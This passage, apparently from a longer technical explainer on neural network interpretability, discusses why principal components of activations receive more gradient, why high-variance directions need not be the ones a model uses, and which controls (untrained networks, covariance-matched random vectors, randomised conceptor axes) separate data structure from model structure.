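The wide axes of the activation cloud stand out from other directions while a model is learning. Bernas and colleagues ran a principal component analysis on activations from the first 30% of training in ten models. They then measured how much of the gradient, which training uses to adjust the weights, fell along the leading axes compared with an equal number of perpendicular directions.

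In the middle of OLMo-1B, the leading axes received about 59 times as much squared gradient per direction early in training and 22 times as much in the last 30%. In the larger EuroBERT model, the ratio fell from 21 to 2.3. The researchers used the same axes for both periods, so part of the decline could be due to the cloud turning.

To see why wide axes receive more gradient, consider a layer that multiplies its input x by a weight matrix. The gradient for those weights is gxᵀ, where g records how the loss changes with the layer's output. Bernas and colleagues subtracted the mean μ from each input and added up the results:

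B = Σⱼ gⱼ(xⱼ − μ)ᵀ

Each input contributes to this sum in proportion to its distance from the mean. If the gⱼ were noise unrelated to the inputs, the expected squared size of B along an axis would still be proportional to the variance along that axis. An axis with 100 times the variance of another would receive 100 times the expected squared gradient, even though it carried no useful signal.

The perpendicular directions in the comparison have less variance, so they don't control for this. A better control would pair each gⱼ with the input of a different token. Any excess over this shuffled version would come from a real connection between the inputs and the loss. Bernas and colleagues also found that removing the leading axes made the gradient more even across directions, but they calculated this from the same matrix B, so the same objection applies.

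Wide directions may still affect learning. Plain gradient descent changes the weights in proportion to the gradient, so the layer's response to wide directions changes fastest. But the gradient results don't show how much the trained model uses those directions when it runs, because its response to narrow directions can catch up. Suppose a linear model has to learn the weights for two inputs with variances of 100 and 1, and each training step reduces the errors in those weights by 50% and 0.5% respectively. After ten steps, the first error has shrunk to 0.1% of its original size and the second only to 95%. After 1,000 steps, the second is below 1% as well, and the finished model can rely equally on both inputs.

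### Equal importance, unequal variance

Experiments with small networks show that two features can matter equally and still differ greatly in variance. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks to report two unrelated facts about a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy fact was the value of one particular entry, and the hard fact was whether the sum of four other entries was odd.

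The networks learned both the easy fact and the hard fact perfectly, and each fact determined exactly one output. But in the layer before the outputs, the easy fact accounted for far more of the variance. On a plot of the two longest principal axes, the activations formed two clusters that matched the easy fact, and the hard fact was almost invisible. Someone looking only at this plot might conclude that the network had learned only the easy fact.

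Training order explained part of the gap, which narrowed when the networks learned the hard fact first, although the easy fact still took up more variance. Hard facts also have more possible encodings. The gap disappeared when the networks learned the hard fact first and Lampinen and colleagues counted the variance from every pattern of the four relevant entries. In transformers, facts that the model had to output earlier in a sequence also tended to take up more variance. The length of an axis can therefore reflect training history or task format rather than importance.

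### Structure in the data and structure in the model

Conversely, activations can contain prominent structure that the model never uses. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (Chughtai and Bushnaq, 2025) distinguishes features of the activations from features of the model. Activations are transformed inputs, so they inherit patterns from the data. If a model's inputs all lie along a complicated curve, its activations may also lie along a curve, even if no later step depends on it.

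The model's own calculations can also create unused structure. Chughtai and Bushnaq give the example of ten neurons that together approximate x². The output uses only one direction in the ten-dimensional space of their activations, and nothing in the activations marks that direction as special.

Principal component analysis can rank a direction first even if the model's output doesn't depend on it. Suppose one neuron outputs x when x is positive and zero otherwise, and a second outputs −x when x is negative and zero otherwise. Adding them gives |x|, the absolute value of x. If x follows a standard normal distribution, the activations have a variance of 0.50 along (1, −1) and 0.18 along (1, 1). The first direction holds 73% of the variance and tracks x including its sign, but the output depends only on the second.

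Readers of the post replied that researchers can already check for this by changing a feature and seeing whether the output changes as expected. Others suggested using gradients to find the right directions. In the two-neuron example, the gradient of the output with respect to the activations is always (1, 1), which is the direction that matters. Another reply was that a layer's activations contain what the model needs for its prediction, so they are still a good place to start.

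Chughtai and Bushnaq accept that their argument is not conclusive, but they point out that anyone who uses gradients or later layers to choose the features is in effect conceding that activations alone are not enough. They also think a successful intervention doesn't prove that a direction is one of the model's features, because a direction merely close to a real feature would pass the same test. Pushing activations along a principal axis of the ellipsoid can therefore change the output simply because the axis has a small component along a direction the model uses.

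### Untrained networks and matched random vectors

An untrained network is a useful control for structure that comes from the data. We give the same inputs to the trained network and to one with the same design but random weights, then compare the two clouds. Structure that appears in both does not depend on training. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that automated interpretability scores for SAE features do not separate trained models from random ones.

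However, the control cannot show what a trained model uses, because a pattern that comes from the data can also be one that the model needs. In Lampinen and colleagues' experiment, a linear readout could recover the easy fact from an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy, and the trained network still relied on that fact for one of its outputs.

When we test whether a concept vector has a special effect on the output, the result depends on which random vectors we compare it with. In the earlier example of a cloud with 1,000 axes of variance 1 and one of variance 1,000, a vector in a uniformly random direction has on average only 0.1% of its squared length along the long axis. If we instead draw vectors from a Gaussian with the cloud's covariance matrix, that axis accounts for half of their average squared length. We can then rescale these vectors to the length of the concept vector.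 If the output is sensitive to the long axis, almost any vector with a sizeable component along it will change the output more than the uniformly random ones do. Only a comparison with the covariance-matched vectors can show whether the concept vector has more effect than ordinary variation of the same size.

Acharya and colleagues used the reverse control in their whitening test, keeping the eigenvalues of a matrix but randomising its axes. The same control could be used for a conceptor. If a conceptor with random axes steered a model as well as the original, the orientation of the cloud could not be why the original worked. Razdan and Balamurugan removed the conceptor from the steering map altogether, which tests the whole matrix but does not separate the effect of its orientation from that of its eigenvalues.
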